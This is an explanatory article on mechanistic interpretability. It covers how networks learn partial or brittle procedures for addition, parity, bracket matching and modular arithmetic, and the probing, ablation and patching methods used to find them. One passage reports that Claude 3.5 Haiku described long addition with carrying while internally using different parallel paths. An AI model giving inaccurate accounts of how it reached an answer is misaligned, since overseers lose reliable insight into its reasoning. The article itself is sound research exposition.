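# Partial and brittle algorithms learned by neural networks: what interpretability research has found

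## What it means for a network to have learned part of an algorithm

A neural network is a computer program whose behaviour depends on a large set of adjustable numbers, its weights. Developers choose a training procedure that changes the weights a little at a time until the network's outputs fit a set of examples. The network's method for turning an input into an answer is a by-product of this training, not a set of rules that developers wrote. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability try to recover that method. *Unboxing the Black Box* (Kowalska and Kwaśnicka, 2025) defines the field as the study of a network's inner computations and their translation into algorithms that people can understand.

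An algorithm is a finite set of steps that gives the right answer for every input of a task. Much of what researchers have recovered from trained networks does not meet this definition. Simple addition is enough to show how a procedure can fall short.

### Three ways to add 47 and 38

To add 47 and 38 by long addition, we start with the ones column, where 7 + 8 = 15, so we write 5 and carry 1. In the tens column, 4 + 3 + 1 = 8, which gives 85. A procedure that omits the carry out of the ones column gives 75 instead, and its answer is ten too low for every sum whose last digits add up to ten or more. This affects 45 of the 100 possible pairs of last digits. The other 55 still give correct answers, so testing only sums like 42 + 36 would not reveal the error.

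A lookup table for addition stores an answer for each pair of numbers, so it needs 10,000 entries to cover the numbers from 0 to 99. If the entry for 47 + 38 is missing or wrong, the table fails only on that sum. It can still answer 38 + 47 correctly, because that pair has its own entry. The table's more serious limitation is that it has no entries for numbers outside its range, so it cannot answer 147 + 38.

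The third way uses a few overlapping rules, none of which computes the sum on its own. For 47 + 38, one rule estimates the size: 47 is a little under 50 and 38 a little under 40, so the sum is near 85. Another rule gives the last digit, since a number ending in 7 plus a number ending in 8 ends in 5. The network then answers with the number ending in 5 that is closest to the estimate, which is correct as long as the estimate is off by less than five. If the estimate is 79, the closest number ending in 5 is 75, and the answer is ten too low. If the last-digit rule for 7 and 8 is missing, the answer is close, perhaps 84 or 86, and only sums with those last digits are affected. If the size rule stops working above 200, the answer to 347 + 238 has the right last digit but the wrong size.

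Anthropic's language model Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59 using something close to this third method. Anthropic researchers traced the calculation in a case study in the Transformer Circuits Thread, an online publication for interpretability research. One path through the network computed that the sum was near 92, a separate path computed that it ended in 5, and together these results gave 95.

### Partial, brittle and hard to inspect

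A procedure is *partial* when it is right on some inputs of a task but lacks cases, steps or precision that a complete algorithm has. The table without an entry for 147 + 38 lacks a case, long addition without the carry lacks a step, and the size estimate that misses by six lacks precision. Whether a procedure is partial depends on the task. A full table up to 99 is complete for sums up to 99 but partial for addition in general.

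A procedure is *brittle* when it is highly accurate on the training distribution but loses accuracy outside it. The training distribution is the range of inputs in a network's training data and how often each kind occurs. An input is out-of-distribution if its kind was absent or very rare in that data.

A procedure is *hard to inspect* when it is spread across many components of the network or matches no description that people already have. A procedure can be hard to inspect whether or not its answers are right.

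A procedure's partiality, brittleness and legibility are largely independent. Long addition without the carry is partial but not brittle, because it fails as often on ordinary training sums as on any others, and its fault is easy to find. The addition table up to 99 is brittle and easy to inspect. A faultless long addition scattered over thousands of neurons would be hard to inspect but neither partial nor brittle. Brittleness does imply partiality for the wider task, because a brittle procedure must have a gap somewhere, but a partial procedure need not be brittle.

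Some trained networks learn a complete procedure. *Increasing Trust in Language Models through the Reuse of Verified Circuits* (2024) describes a small network for adding whole numbers whose procedure the researchers verified in full. They had to examine the network's internals to do this, because its weights are not labeled with the steps they carry out.

Large networks are much harder to interpret. One reason is that a single neuron often responds to several unrelated concepts, which researchers call polysemanticity. A leading explanation, the superposition hypothesis, is that a network encodes more concepts than it has dimensions, so the concepts have to share dimensions. In their survey *Understanding AI from the Inside*, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) stress that this remains a hypothesis for large language models, and that polysemantic neurons can also arise when a network has enough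 dimensions for its concepts. According to Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025), people needed a few hours to understand the circuits behind a prompt of only tens of words, and even then the method captured a fraction of the computation.

### The parts of a transformer

Most networks that interpretability researchers now study are transformers, the design behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. Before a transformer processes text, software splits the text into pieces called tokens. In Llama3-8B, a language model from Meta, every whole number from 0 to 999 is a single token, so "47 + 38 =" is four tokens.

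At each token's position the network keeps a running vector, a long list of numbers called the residual stream. It starts as an encoding of the token itself. Each layer then reads the stream and adds something to it:

stream after the layer = stream before it + attention output + MLP output

Each layer only adds to a token's vector, so the final vector is the sum of the token's encoding and everything the layers added. Researchers can therefore ask how much each component contributed to an answer.

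Attention heads move information between positions in the text. A head computes a weight for each position (in a language model, the current one and those before it), takes a weighted average of information from those positions, and adds the result to the stream. Multi-layer perceptron (MLP) layers consist of neurons and work on each position separately. A neuron multiplies the stream by its input weights, sums the products, and passes the total through a simple function, such as one that replaces negative numbers with zero. It then adds a fixed output vector, scaled by the result, to the stream. For 47 + 38, attention heads might bring information about both numbers to the position of the "=" sign, where neurons could combine it.

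After the last layer, one more matrix turns the stream into a score, called a logit, for every token in the vocabulary. A standard formula converts the logits into probabilities. If the token "85" has the highest logit, the network's most likely output is 85.

A recurrent network, an older design, reads its input one item at a time and uses the same weights at every step to update a single internal state. That state has to hold everything the network retains about earlier items.

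### Behavioural tests

Researchers usually begin by running the network on many inputs and comparing its answers with the correct ones. These tests are quick and easy to run, and they are the only direct way to find out where a network fails, but they reveal much less about why. For example, a network that answers 75 to 47 + 38 could be doing long addition without the carry, or it could equally be estimating the size of the sum and coming out ten too low. Testing more sums would distinguish these two explanations. But even testing every sum up to 99 would not distinguish a complete lookup table from long addition, because both give the same answers.

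Asking a language model how it got its answer is another behavioural test, and a poor way to find out which algorithm it used. In the Transformer Circuits Thread study, Claude 3.5 Haiku's output when asked about 36 + 59 described adding the ones, carrying the 1 and adding the tens, but the same two paths as before were active inside the model. The study's explanation is that the model learned to write explanations from human text and learned to add separately.

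### Probes and the logit lens

Researchers next look at the network's activations, the numbers its components produce while it processes an input. A probe is a small classifier, often linear, that they train to predict a given quantity from these activations. To look for a carry, they would record activations on thousands of sums, label each sum by whether it involves a carry, train the probe on most of them and test it on the rest.

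High accuracy can be misleading because the probe may have picked up another pattern that correlates with the label, or may be powerful enough to fit almost anything. A common check is to train the same kind of probe on random labels and subtract its accuracy from the original probe's. If a probe scores 95 percent on the real labels and 90 percent on the random ones, its high accuracy is only weak evidence of what the network has learned. Barez and colleagues recommend this control, along with using the simplest probe that works.

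The other way is more fundamental. A quantity can be perfectly readable and still play no part in the answer. Geiger, Lu and colleagues (2021), in *Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks*, built a tiny network that makes this exact. It takes three digits i, j and k and has three internal units:

- unit 1 holds i + j
- unit 2 holds i + j + k
- unit 3 holds k

The output weights are 0, 1 and 0, so the output equals the value of unit 2. When the inputs are 4, 3 and 1, the tens column of 47 + 38 with its carry, unit 1 holds 7 and unit 3 holds 1. The network does not first add the digits and then add the carry, although these values suggest that it does. Setting unit 1 to zero or to a thousand leaves the output at 8.

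Trained networks also show this difference between what a probe can read and what the network uses. *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) examined vision transformers, which process images, on a counting task. In the final layer, probes read the count accurately from the activations at the objects' positions, but changing those activations no longer altered the answer. In the middle layers, changing the activations flipped the answer, although probes recovered little about the count. A component with a low probe score may therefore still affect the answer. *Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) separated a probe's evidence into features. Removing features that both the probe and the model relied on flipped the model's output far more often than removing the same number that only the probe relied on.

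The logit lens needs no training. It applies the matrix that normally comes after the last layer to the residual stream at an intermediate layer, which gives the output the network would produce if it stopped there. Applying it to every layer might show "85" entering the top twenty candidates halfway through and reaching first place near the end. Early layers may store information in a format that this matrix does not fit, so a layer may hold the answer even when the lens does not show it. A variant called the tuned lens learns a correction for each layer. Like probes, both versions show information that can be recovered from the stream but may have no effect on the result.

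### Ablation and activation patching

Researchers have to intervene on a network to find out what it uses. Ablation switches off a component by setting its activation to zero or to its average over many inputs. Using the average usually disrupts the network less. An average over arithmetic prompts keeps the information they share, such as that a number should come next, but removes what distinguishes one sum from another.

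If disabling a component breaks the answer, the computation depended on it. The component may not do any of the addition, though, because disabling one that only detects that the text is arithmetic would also break the sum. If the answer survives, the component may still matter, because some networks contain backup heads, which become active when another head fails. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) mentions a measured case in which the backup made up for about 70 percent of the lost effect, so the original head looked much less important than it was.

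Activation patching is more selective. Instead of erasing an activation, it replaces it with the value the same component had on a different input. Heimersheim and Nanda use the prompts "The Colosseum is in" and "The Louvre is in":

1. Run the network on the Louvre prompt and save its activations.
2. Run it on the Colosseum prompt, but overwrite one component's activation with the saved one.
3. Check how far the logits have moved from "Rome" towards "Paris".
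4. Repeat for every component of interest.

The two prompts differ only in the landmark, so a shift in the logits points to components that process the landmark. If the second prompt is instead an Italian version of the Colosseum prompt, the experiment identifies components that track the language. A patching result always concerns the difference between two inputs, and it holds for the kind of inputs used in the experiment.

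The result of a patching experiment also depends on the direction of the patch. In the two-rule adder above, copying only the last-digit signal from the run on 47 + 38 into the run on 12 + 21 changes the output from 33 to 35, the nearest number ending in 5. Copying only the size signal changes it to 83. Neither patch restores 85, the answer to 47 + 38, so a researcher looking for a single component sufficient to restore the right answer would find neither rule. Patching from 12 + 21 into 47 + 38 reveals both rules, because corrupting either signal makes the answer wrong. Redundant components show the opposite pattern, since restoring any one of them is enough to recover the right answer, but corrupting any one of them changes nothing.

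### Circuits and the faithfulness score

From such experiments researchers assemble a circuit, a subset of the network's components, with their connections, that carries out a given task. To test it they leave the circuit running, ablate everything else, and measure how much of the original performance remains. The usual measure is faithfulness:

F = (circuit score − score with everything ablated) / (full model score − score with everything ablated)

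Suppose the full model scores 0.90 on a set of sums, the model with every component ablated scores 0.10, and the circuit alone scores 0.74. Then F = (0.74 − 0.10) / (0.90 − 0.10) = 0.64 / 0.80 = 0.8, so the circuit reproduces 80 percent of the performance that the components add. The formula subtracts 0.10 because a fully ablated network may still score above zero. A second test ablates the circuit and keeps the rest of the model. If the circuit contains everything relevant, performance should drop to the fully ablated level, which corresponds to a completeness score of 0 in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026).

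Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024) found in *Arithmetic Without Algorithms* that Llama3-8B does arithmetic with a bag of heuristics, many small rules whose contributions add up. The circuit they started from had an average faithfulness of 0.96. They could tell from this score that the circuit contained the computation, but they had to examine individual neurons to discover that the computation was a bag of heuristics. A circuit that did long addition could have scored just as well. The score also depends on the choice of ablation, and according to *CircuitKIT* (2026) that choice can even reverse which of two methods looks better.

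Nikankin and colleagues found and scored their circuit on sums that the model already answered correctly. This is a common way to keep noise out of the measurement, but it means that a high score does not explain the model's mistakes. Barez and colleagues add that components outside a circuit may handle the edge cases, so a circuit can look almost perfect on ordinary inputs and still omit parts that matter for unusual ones.

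## What theory says networks can compute and what training will find

Training changes a network's weights to lower the training loss, a number that measures how far its outputs are from the right ones. For n examples it is

L = (error on example 1 + … + error on example n) / n

Each error in the training loss depends only on the network's output for that example, so the loss doesn't depend on how the network computes its outputs or on what it outputs for inputs outside the training set. Two procedures that agree on every training example therefore have the same loss, and the data give no reason to prefer either.

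Take the parity of a bit string, which is odd if the string contains an odd number of 1s and even otherwise. Here are two rules for it:

- **Flip rule:** start at "even", read the string from left to right, and switch between "even" and "odd" at every 1.
- **Table rule:** count the 1s and look up the answer in a table that is correct for counts from 0 to 40. For any higher count, answer "even".

The flip rule and the table rule agree on all of the about two trillion strings of up to 40 bits. On a string of forty-one 1s, the flip rule correctly gives "odd", but the table rule gives "even". A network trained on all the shorter strings could have learned either rule.

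Real training data cover far less than that. If 1s and 0s are equally likely, only about seven in every ten million 40-bit strings contain 35 or more 1s. A table with wrong entries for those counts would add almost nothing to the network's training loss.

Several procedures can fit the same training data, so which one a network learns depends on its architecture, its starting weights, and its training method, including any penalty on large weights. Researchers call the resulting preference for some procedures over others an inductive bias. Theory can help identify which procedures a transformer can carry out and which of those its bias favours.

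### Shortcuts past a step-by-step machine

The flip rule is an example of a finite automaton. A finite automaton has a finite set of states Q, a finite set of input symbols, a starting state, an output for each state, and a transition function δ that gives the next state from the current state and the next symbol:

q(t) = δ(q(t−1), symbol t)

For parity, the states are "even" and "odd", and so are the outputs. The symbol 1 switches the state and 0 leaves it unchanged, so the string 1, 0, 1, 1 takes the machine through odd, odd, even, odd. A recurrent network can implement this directly, because it also updates one state per symbol. A transformer has a fixed number of layers, usually far fewer than the symbols in its input, so it can't use a separate layer for each step.

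Liu, Ash and colleagues (2022), in *Transformers Learn Shortcuts to Automata*, proved that transformers can simulate finite automata using shortcuts, which they define as solutions whose number of layers grows more slowly than the input length. Their most general construction combines symbols instead of tracking the state one symbol at a time. Each symbol acts as a function from states to states. For parity (whether the number of 1s is odd or even), 1 means "switch" and 0 means "keep". Two neighbouring functions can be merged into one, so "switch" followed by "switch" becomes "keep". Each layer does one round of merging. The first round covers pairs of symbols, the second covers groups of four, and the group size doubles with each further round. Eight symbols take three rounds and a hundred take seven.

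One transformer layer is enough to compute parity. An attention head that weights every position equally computes the share of 1s so far. After 1, 0, 1, 1, the share is 0.75, or three 1s in four positions. The MLP then maps the count 3 to "odd".

| Machine | Layers that suffice for T symbols |
|---|---|
| Any finite automaton | Proportional to log T |
| Any "solvable" automaton | Proportional to \|Q\|² log \|Q\|, whatever T is |
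| A walk along a line of cells with a wall at each end | 2, if the network can also take maximums |
| Parity | 1 |

The bound for solvable automata comes from the Krohn–Rhodes theorem of 1965, which splits automata into simple parts much as whole numbers split into primes. The parts of a solvable automaton are counters that wrap around, such as parity, and memory cells that an input can overwrite. They form a chain whose length depends on the number of states, not on T, and one transformer layer can simulate either kind of part. The required width can grow exponentially or faster with the number of states. An automaton that tracks the order of five objects under every possible shuffle is not solvable. No transformer of fixed depth and reasonable width and precision can simulate such automata at all input lengths, unless the complexity classes TC⁰ and NC¹ turn out to be the same.

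These proofs show that suitable weights exist, not that training will find them. Liu and colleagues tested this by training transformers of 1 to 16 layers, similar in design to OpenAI's GPT-2, on 19 automata with random inputs of 100 symbols. Training used at most a million strings, too small a fraction of the possible ones for memorization to work. For every automaton, the best of 20 runs at some depth got more than 99 percent of the states right on new strings. Tracking shuffles of five objects took many layers. The best accuracy was 7.9 percent with one layer and 99.3 percent with thirteen. Training was also unreliable. On parity with two layers, the best run reached 99.8 percent, but the median run reached only 83 percent.

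Liu and colleagues trained transformers to compute the parity of 40-bit strings in which 1s and 0s were equally likely, then tested them on strings with the share of 1s varied from 5 to 95 percent. Accuracy fell sharply as the share moved away from half. Errors were more common when the number of 1s was one that rarely occurred in training, as we would expect if the network counts the 1s and looks up the answer for that count. An LSTM, a type of recurrent network, made no errors on these strings. The transformers' accuracy also dropped sharply on strings longer than those in training.

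The transformers did worse on low counts than on high ones. Liu and colleagues suggest a reason: the networks had to give the parity at every position during training, so low counts appeared mostly near the start of a string, and the networks may have tied the count to the position. Randomly shifting the positions during training improved accuracy on low counts considerably. It also improved accuracy on longer strings, but the networks still made some errors there.

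The evidence for a count table in these networks is behavioural, because Liu and colleagues did not trace the parity computation through the weights. They explicitly do not claim that trained networks match the constructions in their proofs. But they did examine attention in networks trained on the walk between walls, where some heads averaged over all positions and others attended to the most recent visit to a wall. Both patterns fit the two-layer construction.

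With a full table, the counting shortcut is exact on every string up to the table's limit, but training fills in only the entries needed for the training data. Liu and colleagues also steered transformers towards the flip rule. They wrote each state into the text after its symbol, a technique called a scratchpad, so that the network could compute the next state from the previous one and a single new symbol. They also biased attention towards recent positions, because a network can ignore the written states and count anyway. With both changes, the transformers made no errors on skewed strings or on longer ones.

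### Which tasks carry over to longer inputs

Some tasks need no such help, and *What Algorithms can Transformers Learn?* (Zhou, Bradley and colleagues, 2023) proposed a way to tell which. It started from RASP, a programming language without loops whose operations correspond to what transformer layers can do. A RASP program can apply a function at each position separately, as an MLP layer does, or compare pairs of positions and average values from the ones it selects, as an attention head does.

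Their restricted version, RASP-L, leaves out operations that a transformer could represent but would have difficulty learning. It uses only small whole numbers. A program may compare two positions or move to the next one, but may not do other arithmetic on positions, such as halving them. If a network learns such arithmetic on 20-token inputs, what it has learned may not work on 50-token inputs.

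According to the RASP-L conjecture, a transformer that has reached near-perfect accuracy on its training distribution will probably generalize to longer inputs if three conditions hold:

1. A single transformer can do the task at every length.
2. A RASP-L program can express the solution.
3. The training data are diverse enough that no shorter RASP-L program fits them and fails elsewhere.

Zhou and colleagues derive this from a toy model in which training tends to find the shortest RASP-L program that fits the data.

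The third condition is needed because more than one rule can fit the training data. In the counting task, the network receives two numbers, such as 2 and 5, and has to output 2, 3, 4, 5 and stop. A short program does this at any length: output the first number, keep adding one to the latest number, and stop at the second. Networks trained on sequences of up to 50 numbers were almost perfect on sequences of 100. Networks trained on sequences of a single length did not generalize at all. When all the training sequences have the same length, a rule that stops after a fixed number of tokens fits them as well as the short program does.

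Networks generalized to longer inputs on four tasks that have short programs: counting, sorting, finding the most frequent symbol, and copying a string without repeated symbols. They did not generalize on addition, parity, or copying a string made of only two symbols. On addition and parity, accuracy was no better than chance on inputs five tokens longer than those in training. The two copying tasks are similar, but if no symbol repeats, the network can find the current symbol in the original and output the one that followed it. When symbols repeat, the current symbol may match several places in the original, so the network has to keep track of exact positions.

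Zhou and colleagues then changed the tasks to test whether generalization would change as the conjecture predicts. Such a test provides stronger evidence than using the conjecture to separate known successes from known failures.

- **Addition:** they put a marker before each digit, to help the network find matching digits, and had it write the answer from the ones digit up, so that each carry depended on what it had just written. Most runs trained on more than 40 digits then added 50-digit numbers perfectly, even with the longest possible chains of carries. In the usual digit order, the markers were enough for random sums, which rarely have long chains, but the networks failed on the longest chains until the training data included carry chains of every length.
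- **Parity:** with markers and a scratchpad for the running parity, every run trained on strings of up to 40 bits was perfect at 50.
- **Most frequent symbol:** a scratchpad that would seem natural to a person, but that requires a longer RASP-L program, made the networks worse.

The conjecture's "hard" tasks are those for which Zhou and colleagues could not write a short program, but a shorter one might exist. Finding the shortest program that fits a dataset is probably intractable, so nobody can check the third condition in advance. The conjecture also doesn't predict how far beyond the training length a network will remain accurate. *How Far Can Transformers Reason?* (2024) objects that a large transformer with random starting weights would probably mix many computations together, so a short program may exist without being easy to learn. *Looped Transformers for Length Generalization* (2024)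 adds the missing loops by running the same layers repeatedly, more times for harder inputs, and its networks generalize better on copying, parity and addition.

More recent theory makes parts of this precise. *Length Generalization Bounds for Transformers* (2026) recounts a 2025 proof of a version of the conjecture for C-RASP, another relative of RASP. Under an idealized procedure for inferring a transformer from data, length generalization is guaranteed for exactly those formal languages that C-RASP can define. This gives a well-defined class of tasks, where previously there was only a list of programs that people had managed to write. Length generalization should be harder to achieve with gradient-based training on limited data. The same paper notes that scaling laws can predict a model's loss but not its length generalization, which is unsurprising if procedures with equal loss can differ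 on long inputs.

Henry, Rizvi-Martel and Hahn (2026), in *Quantitative Generalization Bounds for Multi-Layer Transformers*, ask how much data a transformer needs, counting both the number of training strings and their length. They find that training on longer strings can be exponentially more efficient than training on more strings, and their experiments support this. The two parity rules suggest why. They agree on every string of 40 bits or fewer, so more strings of those lengths can't separate them, but a single string of forty-one 1s can.

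None of this guarantees that a given trained network will generalize. For instance, *Compositional Generalization in Autoregressive Models via Logit Composition* (2026) proves that a combination of models can retain its components' abilities at a new length, but only if each component already works at that length.

### Different internals with the same behaviour

Even if the training data determined the right answer for every possible input, they would not determine how the network computes it. *Transformers are uninterpretable with myopic methods* (Wen, Liu and colleagues, 2023) shows this for nested brackets, where "[()]" is valid and "([)]" is not. To predict a closing bracket, a network needs the type of the last unmatched opening bracket. The textbook method keeps open brackets on a stack and removes each one when its partner arrives. One might expect a transformer that worked this way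 to focus its attention on the last unmatched opening bracket.

Wen and colleagues analysed two-layer transformers whose first layer passes on only the type and nesting depth of each bracket. They proved that such a network can predict optimally at every length only if the contributions of a bracket and its partner cancel out in the second layer. They call this the balance condition. The argument goes like this:

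1. Take the start of a valid string and insert β matched pairs, such as "()()()". This doesn't change which closing bracket is allowed next.
2. Let v be what the rest of the string contributes to the second layer's attention output, and u what each inserted pair contributes. The total is v + βu.
3. The network rescales this total to a fixed length. If u is not zero, then for large β the result points almost exactly along u, and the information in v about the last unmatched bracket disappears.
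4. So u must be zero.

They also proved the converse for a suitable construction: if the condition holds, a sufficiently capable MLP can produce the optimal predictions.

The balance condition restricts the sum of the contributions but leaves the network largely free in where it attends. Even equal attention to every position can satisfy it, so a transformer can generate nested brackets of any length with an attention pattern that does not reflect their structure. Wen and colleagues trained networks with attention fixed this way, and the networks reached more than 99 percent accuracy.

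Ordinary training also produced varied attention patterns. Wen and colleagues trained small two-layer networks from 40 random starts on strings of fewer than 28 brackets, and all the networks got at least 97 percent of closing brackets right on similar strings. Yet the average squared difference between their attention patterns on a test string was 2.20, not far below the 2.85 for completely random patterns. It fell to 0.24 when the researchers fixed the first layer to pass on only type and depth, so the variety depends heavily on how constrained the architecture is. The trained networks did much worse on strings of 400 to 500 brackets, but improved when the researchers added a training penalty for violating balance.

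A further theorem shows that one large random transformer can be pruned to give two smaller ones that behave differently but share any chosen weight matrix exactly. Wen and colleagues conclude that reading one head or one matrix alone can mislead. Their results do not rule out an analysis of the whole network.

### Are networks bags of heuristics throughout?

Some interpretability researchers have proposed a general account in which trained networks are entirely bags of heuristics. In this view, each layer applies many small rules fitted to the training data, later layers apply rules to the results of earlier ones, and larger networks are more capable because they have more rules and combine them better.

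There is a good case that language models work largely by combining simple heuristics. A single layer can't do anything very elaborate, and the residual stream adds up contributions from many components, which suits rules that each shift the answer a little. Arithmetic has a short, exact algorithm, yet Nikankin and colleagues found that Llama3-8B does it with a bag of heuristics. If a network uses heuristics even there, it seems likely to use them for tasks such as rephrasing a paragraph, for which nobody can write down an algorithm. However, simple rules are easier for researchers to find than complicated structures, so published findings probably overrepresent them.

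The main objection is that the hypothesis predicts too little to be refuted. Long addition can be written as 200 small rules, one for each pair of digits with and without an incoming carry. One rule is "if the digits are 7 and 8 and nothing was carried, write 5 and carry 1." A network that applied these rules column by column would be running a complete algorithm, but it would still count as a bag of heuristics in the loose sense, as would any other computation if it were written out with enough rules.

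The hypothesis doesn't imply that people will be able to understand the rules, although its defenders reply to critics that it predicts this. A processor described gate by gate isn't easy to understand, even though each of its logic gates is.

The hypothesis becomes testable if its supporters say in advance what would not count as a bag of heuristics. They might require that each rule depend on only a few earlier ones, or that the rules' contributions add up, with no fixed order of steps. Long addition fails the second requirement because the tens digit depends on the carry from the ones column. Researchers could look for this dependence in a network by patching the carry and checking whether the tens digit changes. This version of the hypothesis can hold for one task and not another, so a single result about arithmetic can't establish it for networks in general.

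### Does training search for simple programs?

The rival hypothesis is that training amounts to a search for simple programs, built from reusable parts, that explain the data. It is inspired by Solomonoff induction, a 1960s theory of an ideal learner that considers every program consistent with its observations and gives shorter ones more weight. No computer can do this exactly, but under this hypothesis, training a neural network achieves something similar by other means.

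The best evidence for a preference of this kind is that networks often generalize when they could have memorized. An image classifier can learn a training set with completely random labels, so it could memorize the real labels too, yet when trained on them it does well on new images. Researchers have also found reusable parts inside networks. In the image classifier InceptionV1, for example, a car detector draws on detectors for wheels, windows and car bodies. Small networks trained on modular addition can move from memorized answers to a general trigonometric method.

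Zhou and colleagues tested the idea more directly by training a transformer to decide whether all 20 bits of an input were 1. In the training data the last five bits were always 1, so a rule that checked only the first fifteen would have fit perfectly. They tested the network on inputs whose only 0s were among the last five bits, and it got every one right. In RASP-L the program that looks for a 0 anywhere takes one line, and ignoring the last five positions would make it longer.

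This result supports a preference for simplicity, but what that preference predicts depends on how simplicity is defined. Another theory measures simplicity by the degree of the polynomial that fits the data, and predicts that the network will ignore the last five bits because they never vary in training. Zhou and colleagues also report that MLP-only networks do not behave as the transformer did. So the claim that training prefers simple programs predicts nothing until someone specifies the language in which program length is measured. If researchers can choose the language after seeing the result, the program-synthesis hypothesis is as hard to refute as the loose version of the heuristics hypothesis. When length is measured in RASP-L, the hypothesis makes predictions that mostly held in Zhou and colleagues' tasks, though a later experiment on sorting is evidence against a general bias towards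 simplicity.

The theory also has gaps. Programs are discrete but weights vary continuously, so one network's weights can change gradually into those of a network that works differently, with no obvious point at which one program becomes the other. No one has explained how training, by making small local changes to the weights, could search a space of programs far too large to search directly.

Supporters of the hypothesis say most trained networks may look untidy because researchers are studying them at the wrong level. Similarly, someone who studied a games console one transistor at a time would not find the game's subroutines. This explanation may be right, but it also means that failing to find a program is very weak evidence against the hypothesis.

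Even a strong preference for simple programs would not ensure that training finds a complete algorithm. The shortest program that fits the data may stop counting after 50 numbers, or look up parity in a table that ends at 40. Such a program could be easy to read but fail as soon as an input exceeds its limit.

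## Small networks taken apart weight by weight

In a small enough network, researchers can trace the whole computation and identify the procedure it learned. The task they understand best is modular addition, where the answer is the remainder after dividing a + b by a fixed number P, called the modulus. On a 12-hour clock, for example, P is 12 and 10 + 5 = 3.

### Addition on a circle

In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability* (2023), Nanda, Chan and colleagues trained a one-layer transformer with 512 neurons on addition modulo 113. They used 30 percent of the 12,769 (113 × 113) possible questions as training data. The network first memorized these and did badly on the rest. After about 10,000 passes through the training data, its accuracy on the unseen questions rose to nearly 100 percent. Researchers call this late generalization grokking.

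The algorithm they found in the weights places the numbers from 0 to 112 around a circle and adds their angles. On a circle of frequency k, the number a sits at the angle wa, where w = 2πk/113. The network then works like this:

1. The embedding turns a and b into the coordinates (cos wa, sin wa) and (cos wb, sin wb).
2. The attention and MLP layers combine them with two trigonometric identities:
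   cos w(a+b) = cos wa cos wb − sin wa sin wb
   sin w(a+b) = sin wa cos wb + cos wa sin wb
3. The output weights score each candidate answer c:
   cos w(a+b−c) = cos w(a+b) cos wc + sin w(a+b) sin wc
4. The scores from several circles add up to the logit for c.

The score in step 3 reaches its maximum of 1 when c is the right answer. Sums above 112 need no special treatment, because a full turn returns to the same point.

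One circle would be enough in principle, but the right answer would score 1 and its neighbours on the circle 0.998, a very small margin. This network used five circles, with k = 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. An answer that is off by 8 is next to the right one on the circle with k = 14, but almost opposite it on the circle with k = 35, where it scores −0.99. If the five circles count equally, the right answer totals 5 and the other totals about 1.4.

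Nanda and colleagues first noticed the circles because the weights were periodic. They used a Fourier transform, which splits a pattern into waves, and found only six frequencies with non-negligible amplitude in the embedding. Later parts of the network used five of them. The map from neurons to logits consisted almost entirely of ten directions, a cosine and a sine for each of these five frequencies. Along these directions, the identities in step 2 accounted for 93 to 98 percent of the variation in the neurons' activity.

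Their ablations are stronger evidence because they show that the network depends on these waves. Removing any one of the five frequencies from the logits made the loss much worse. Keeping only those five lowered the loss by 70 percent, so the rest was mostly noise. When they removed the ten directions from the MLP's output, the network did worse than uniform guessing. Replacing 433 of the 512 neurons with simple trigonometric formulas raised the loss by 3 percent and left accuracy unchanged.

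The analysis also explains the sudden jump in accuracy. The network had memorized its training questions by about pass 1,400. Over the next 8,000 passes the circular mechanism grew steadily, but the memorized answers still interfered on unseen questions. Accuracy on those questions jumped only when weight decay, a penalty on large weights, removed the memorized answers. The circular mechanism needed smaller weights than memorization did, so the penalty favoured it. Networks trained without weight decay or some other regularization did not grok.

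This is a complete algorithm for its task, at least for the 12,769 questions the network can receive. *A Mechanistic Study of Algorithmic Generalization in Diffusion Models on Modular Arithmetic* (2026) found the same identities in an image generator trained to add numbers shown as images.

### The Clock and the Pizza

Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Clock and the Pizza*, call this algorithm the Clock and showed that a small change to the network leads to a different one. They trained transformers on addition modulo 59. In one of them they fixed the attention so that it always weighted both numbers equally. Such a network can't use attention to multiply the coordinates of a and b, as the Clock requires. Before the MLP it can only average the two points:

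average = cos(w(a−b)/2) × (cos(w(a+b)/2), sin(w(a+b)/2))

The average lies inside the circle. Its direction depends on the sum a + b, and its distance from the centre depends on the difference a − b. The averages of all pairs with the same sum fall on one line through the centre, and the region around that line looks like two opposite slices of a pizza.

The MLP then doubles the angle, which turns half the sum into the sum and makes the two opposite slices count as one. It can do this with absolute values, which are easy to build from neurons that use ReLU, the function that replaces negative numbers with zero. For example, |cos t| − |sin t| is close to cos 2t for every angle t. The resulting scores differ from the Clock's by one factor:

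Clock: cos(w(a+b−c))
Pizza: |cos(w(a−b)/2)| × cos(w(a+b−c))

The extra factor is the Pizza's weakness. On a 12-hour clock, 1 is opposite 7 and 2 is opposite 8, so both pairs average to the centre of the circle. The first pair adds up to 8 and the second to 10, but their averages are the same, so they can't be used to distinguish the two sums.

With 59 numbers no pair is exactly opposite, but some come close. The network that Zhong and colleagues analysed had three main circles, with k = 17, 3 and 44. For 12 + 2 = 14, the factor on each is:

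| Circle | Strength of the signal for 12 and 2 |
|---|---|
| k = 17 | 0.93 |
| k = 3 | 0.03 |
| k = 44 | 0.13 |

On the circle with k = 3, the numbers 12 and 2 are almost opposite, so that circle contributes almost nothing. On the circle with k = 17, they are close together and the signal is strong. Adding the three circles with equal weight gives 1.09 for the right answer, 14, and 0.93 for the best wrong answers, 7 and 21. For 28 + 2, the weak circle is k = 17 instead, and the other two give signals of 0.53 and 0.34.

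Zhong and colleagues checked this by deleting circles from the embedding. With a single circle, the network got 32.8 percent of sums right, and its accuracy fell to zero at particular differences between a and b. With three circles it got 91.4 percent right, although a footnote gives 99.7 percent for the three main ones. With six it got every sum right. Each circle is therefore a partial algorithm that fails on a predictable set of inputs, and the full network gets every sum right only because its circles fail on different inputs. The Clock network needed only three circles to get every sum right, and its accuracy with a single circle did not depend on the difference between a and b.

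### What decides between them

Zhong and colleagues trained networks with different mixes of fixed and ordinary attention to see how architecture affects which algorithm a network learns. They classified each network by how similarly its logits responded to small changes in a and in b, and by how much the right answer's logit depended on a − b. The similarity was 99 percent in the Pizza network, which adds the two embeddings, and 33 percent in the Clock network, which multiplies them.

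Networks with mostly fixed attention learned the Pizza and those with mostly ordinary attention learned the Clock, with a sharp transition between them. In wider networks the transition came at a higher share of ordinary attention. Zhong and colleagues' explanation is that widening a network strengthens its MLP more than its attention, which favours the Pizza because it needs only absolute values.

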